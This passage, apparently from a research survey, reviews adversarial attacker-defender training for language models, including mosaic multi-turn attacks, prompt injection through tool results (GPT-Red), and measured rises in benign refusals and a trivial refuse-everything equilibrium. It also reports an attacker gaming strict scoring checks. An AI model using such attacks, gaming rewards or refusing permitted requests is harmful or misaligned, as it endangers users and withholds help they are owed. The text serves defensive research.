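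*MAGIC* avoids this by requiring a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback always exists, every answer the defender gives with positive probability at this equilibrium is safe. The stronger definition does not make the equilibrium easier to reach, though. *MAGIC* trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, the same procedure that cycles in the scouts game.

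Neither proof covers the defender's usefulness. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which the defender gets −1 if a conversation with a malicious user ends in harm and 0 otherwise. If refusals are always safe, a defender that refuses everything gets 0, the highest possible payoff, whatever the attacker does. Refusing everything is therefore an equilibrium strategy, as is any other strategy that never allows harm. In the scout example, by contrast, the payoff was the team return, which included what the team lost by ignoring both scouts.

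Self-RedTeam's training rewards avoid this problem by mixing in benign requests. The defender earns points for harmless responses and for refusing only harmful requests. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | +2 | 0 |
| **Comply** | −2 | +2 |

With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that tells them apart averages 2. But the attacker must keep sending benign requests, or the defender can go back to refusing everything. The attacker therefore earns a separate reward for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites. The developers treat this reward, and another for the format of the output, as soft versions of rules that both players must follow. They acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training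 reaches one.

La Malfa and colleagues propose considering only defenders that never cause harm, and choosing the one that is most helpful to benign users in the worst case. Unlike a score that adds safety and helpfulness together, this rule doesn't let a defender accept a little harm in exchange for a lot of help. But it can be very restrictive, because a defender that cannot tell a harmful request from a benign one has to refuse both.

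### Why the defender needs memory

That situation arises when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. La Malfa and colleagues call this a *mosaic attack*. Each question is innocuous, but the combined answers are harmful. The last question may be one that an honest user would also ask.

Suppose the defender sees only the current question and answers it with probability p. Then p is both the probability that the honest user gets help and the probability that the attacker succeeds. The defender can rule out harm only by setting p to 0, which gives the honest user no help. Remembering the last few questions does not solve the problem in general, because the attacker can ask the important questions before that window starts. As with Xue and colleagues' filter, more training does not help, because the defender lacks the information it needs.

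The proposed remedy is a *watchman*, a record that the defender updates every turn and consults before answering. If the record always distinguishes histories in which answering is dangerous from those in which it is safe, the defender can refuse only in the dangerous cases. This prevents all harm and guarantees benign users some help under a few conditions, including that refusals are safe and that honest users never need an answer that is dangerous to give.

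An exact watchman can need 2^m states to track m fragments, but the defender only has to store whether it has seen each one, so ten fragments give 1,024 states but take up ten bits. Recognising a dangerous combination can be harder. If the only way to do so is to ask a judge about each subset of the stored items, 20 items require about a million queries. But if adding an item never makes a collection less harmful, one query about the whole collection is enough.

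The watchman's small errors add up over a long conversation. If it wrongly treats a dangerous history as safe with probability at most 1% on each turn, the bound on the probability of harm over 20 turns is 20%. An attacker will also look for histories that the watchman gets wrong, so a low error rate on typical conversations doesn't guarantee a low error rate under attack.

In a team of agents, an attacker could ask one agent for the first fragment and another for the second, so that neither sees the whole. La Malfa and colleagues note that their model covers several coordinated attackers, since one can treat them as a single attacker. The model does not cover several defenders with separate records. These defenders would need a shared record, which attackers could try to tamper with.

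The researchers also trained attackers and defenders on conversations of several turns. When an untrained attacker made new requests, attack success fell from 17.0% to 7.7% with the defender based on Qwen and from 63.0% to 48.5% with the one based on Gemma. Both defenders also refused more benign requests, even though their training included such requests. On another benchmark, the refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma and from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen.

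### Training an attacker against many defenders

The largest of these projects is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's main models. It mainly concerns *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from someone with no authority to give them. For example, a search result might tell an agent to upload private files. The attacker can edit either one tool response, such as a search result, or a limited set of files.

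Each training episode takes these steps:

1. The program draws a task and one defender from a collection of models, and gives the attacker a goal.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on that defender, sees what the defender does and revises the attack. It can repeat this many times.
3. The attacker submits its final version. Automatic checks reject it, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker could not reach.
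4. The program inserts the attack into the task, and the defender continues from there.
5. Both models learn from the result.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A varied collection of defenders removes the incentive to do this, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. In an experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

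This resembles training against a PSRO mixture, except that the attacker can query the defender before attacking, whereas in PSRO it does not know which defender it has drawn. Querying makes the attacker stronger, and it suits OpenAI's purpose because the company deploys one model rather than a hidden random choice among several. The random draw adds variety to the training but does not protect the deployed defender.

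The rewards are not strictly zero-sum. The attacker earns a reward only if a valid attack reaches its goal, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If an attack only distracts the defender into failing the task, the defender loses and the attacker gains nothing. In some tasks with strict automatic checks, the attacker also exploited the scoring by finding requests to which a reasonable reply counted as a violation.

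OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. OpenAI's project summary, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. Robustness to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

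Tests of injections hidden in content that the agent reads are more relevant to communication between agents. Wallace and colleagues tested their attacker on scenarios outside its training, letting it query each model and revise its attacks. Its success rate per attempt was below 4% against GPT-5.6. In a test of the same kind against GPT-5.1, it had succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The per-attempt and per-scenario rates are not directly comparable, because an attacker can try many times in one scenario. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. On the hardest attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of GPT-5.6's training, the model's robustness was between 50% and 89%.

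This test was harder than replaying old attacks because the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6 by trial and error. But the researchers do not report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, and such an attacker might find weaknesses that trial and error misses.

The results carry over only partly to teams of agents. A message from a hacked teammate is more text for an agent to read, so the same training should help against a single message that asks for something clearly outside the task. But while an agent can safely ignore any instruction in a search result, one that distrusted every instruction from its teammates would be useless in a team that delegates work. A hacked teammate can also send many messages, adapt them as the work goes on, or lie about facts without giving any instruction. The training covered mostly single edits, and whether unsafe behaviour spreads from one agent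 to the next was not measured.

### Which of these works reach an equilibrium

None of them computes an equilibrium of the game it trains on, and none measures the regret of the trained players. They use game theory to different extents:

| Work | Defenders train against | Role of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| AdvEvo-MARL | Latest attackers | Stated goal, no test |
| Self-RedTeam | The same model in the attacker's role | Theorem about an equilibrium, no test |
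| MAGIC | Latest attacker, frozen in turn | Theorem about an equilibrium, inferred from a table of attack success |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Latest attacker | Proof that refusing everything is an equilibrium, no test of the trained models |
| GPT-Red | Latest attacker, which faces many defenders | No equilibrium claim |

Training improved the defenders but did not bring them near the equilibrium in the theorems, where no prompt gets a harmful answer. One automated attack method still succeeded in 54.7% of cases against a defender trained with *MAGIC*, down from 75%. Another, a multi-turn method, succeeded in 80% of cases against a Self-RedTeam model, down from 88%. These tests used different judges from those in training, but that is unlikely to explain success rates this high.

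A defender can give a harmful answer even when it is close to equilibrium. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that constructs whole tasks for a tool-using agent, including the user's request and what the tools return. The defender gets +1 or −1 for safety and another +1 or −1 for whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average reward, so the rewards are zero-sum and the attacker also gains when the defender fails the legitimate part. But the defender earns 0 both when it stays safe and fails the task and when it completes the task unsafely. An equilibrium defender has no reason to prefer the safe outcome, so the equilibrium does not guarantee safety. Giving safety more weight than task completion would give the defender a reason to prefer the safe outcome.

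Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attackers built tasks from 100 starting points that the training had not used. The final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original model and 49.82% of the time against the final defender. Attackers and defenders from later in training did better against every opponent.

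Their table is in effect the payoff table of a restricted game, with attack success as the payoff. The latest version is always the better choice, so at equilibrium both sides use their final versions and attacks succeed 49.82% of the time. Mixing in older defenders would not help, and there is no sign of the cycling that makes a mixture necessary in the scouts game. But all the attackers come from one training run, so the table doesn't measure how well the defenders handle attacks that this run never found.

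A PSRO search could continue from this table with new attackers. For a team of agents, the attackers would have to rewrite messages between agents and be rewarded for causing wrong answers as well as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues leave communication between agents to future work.
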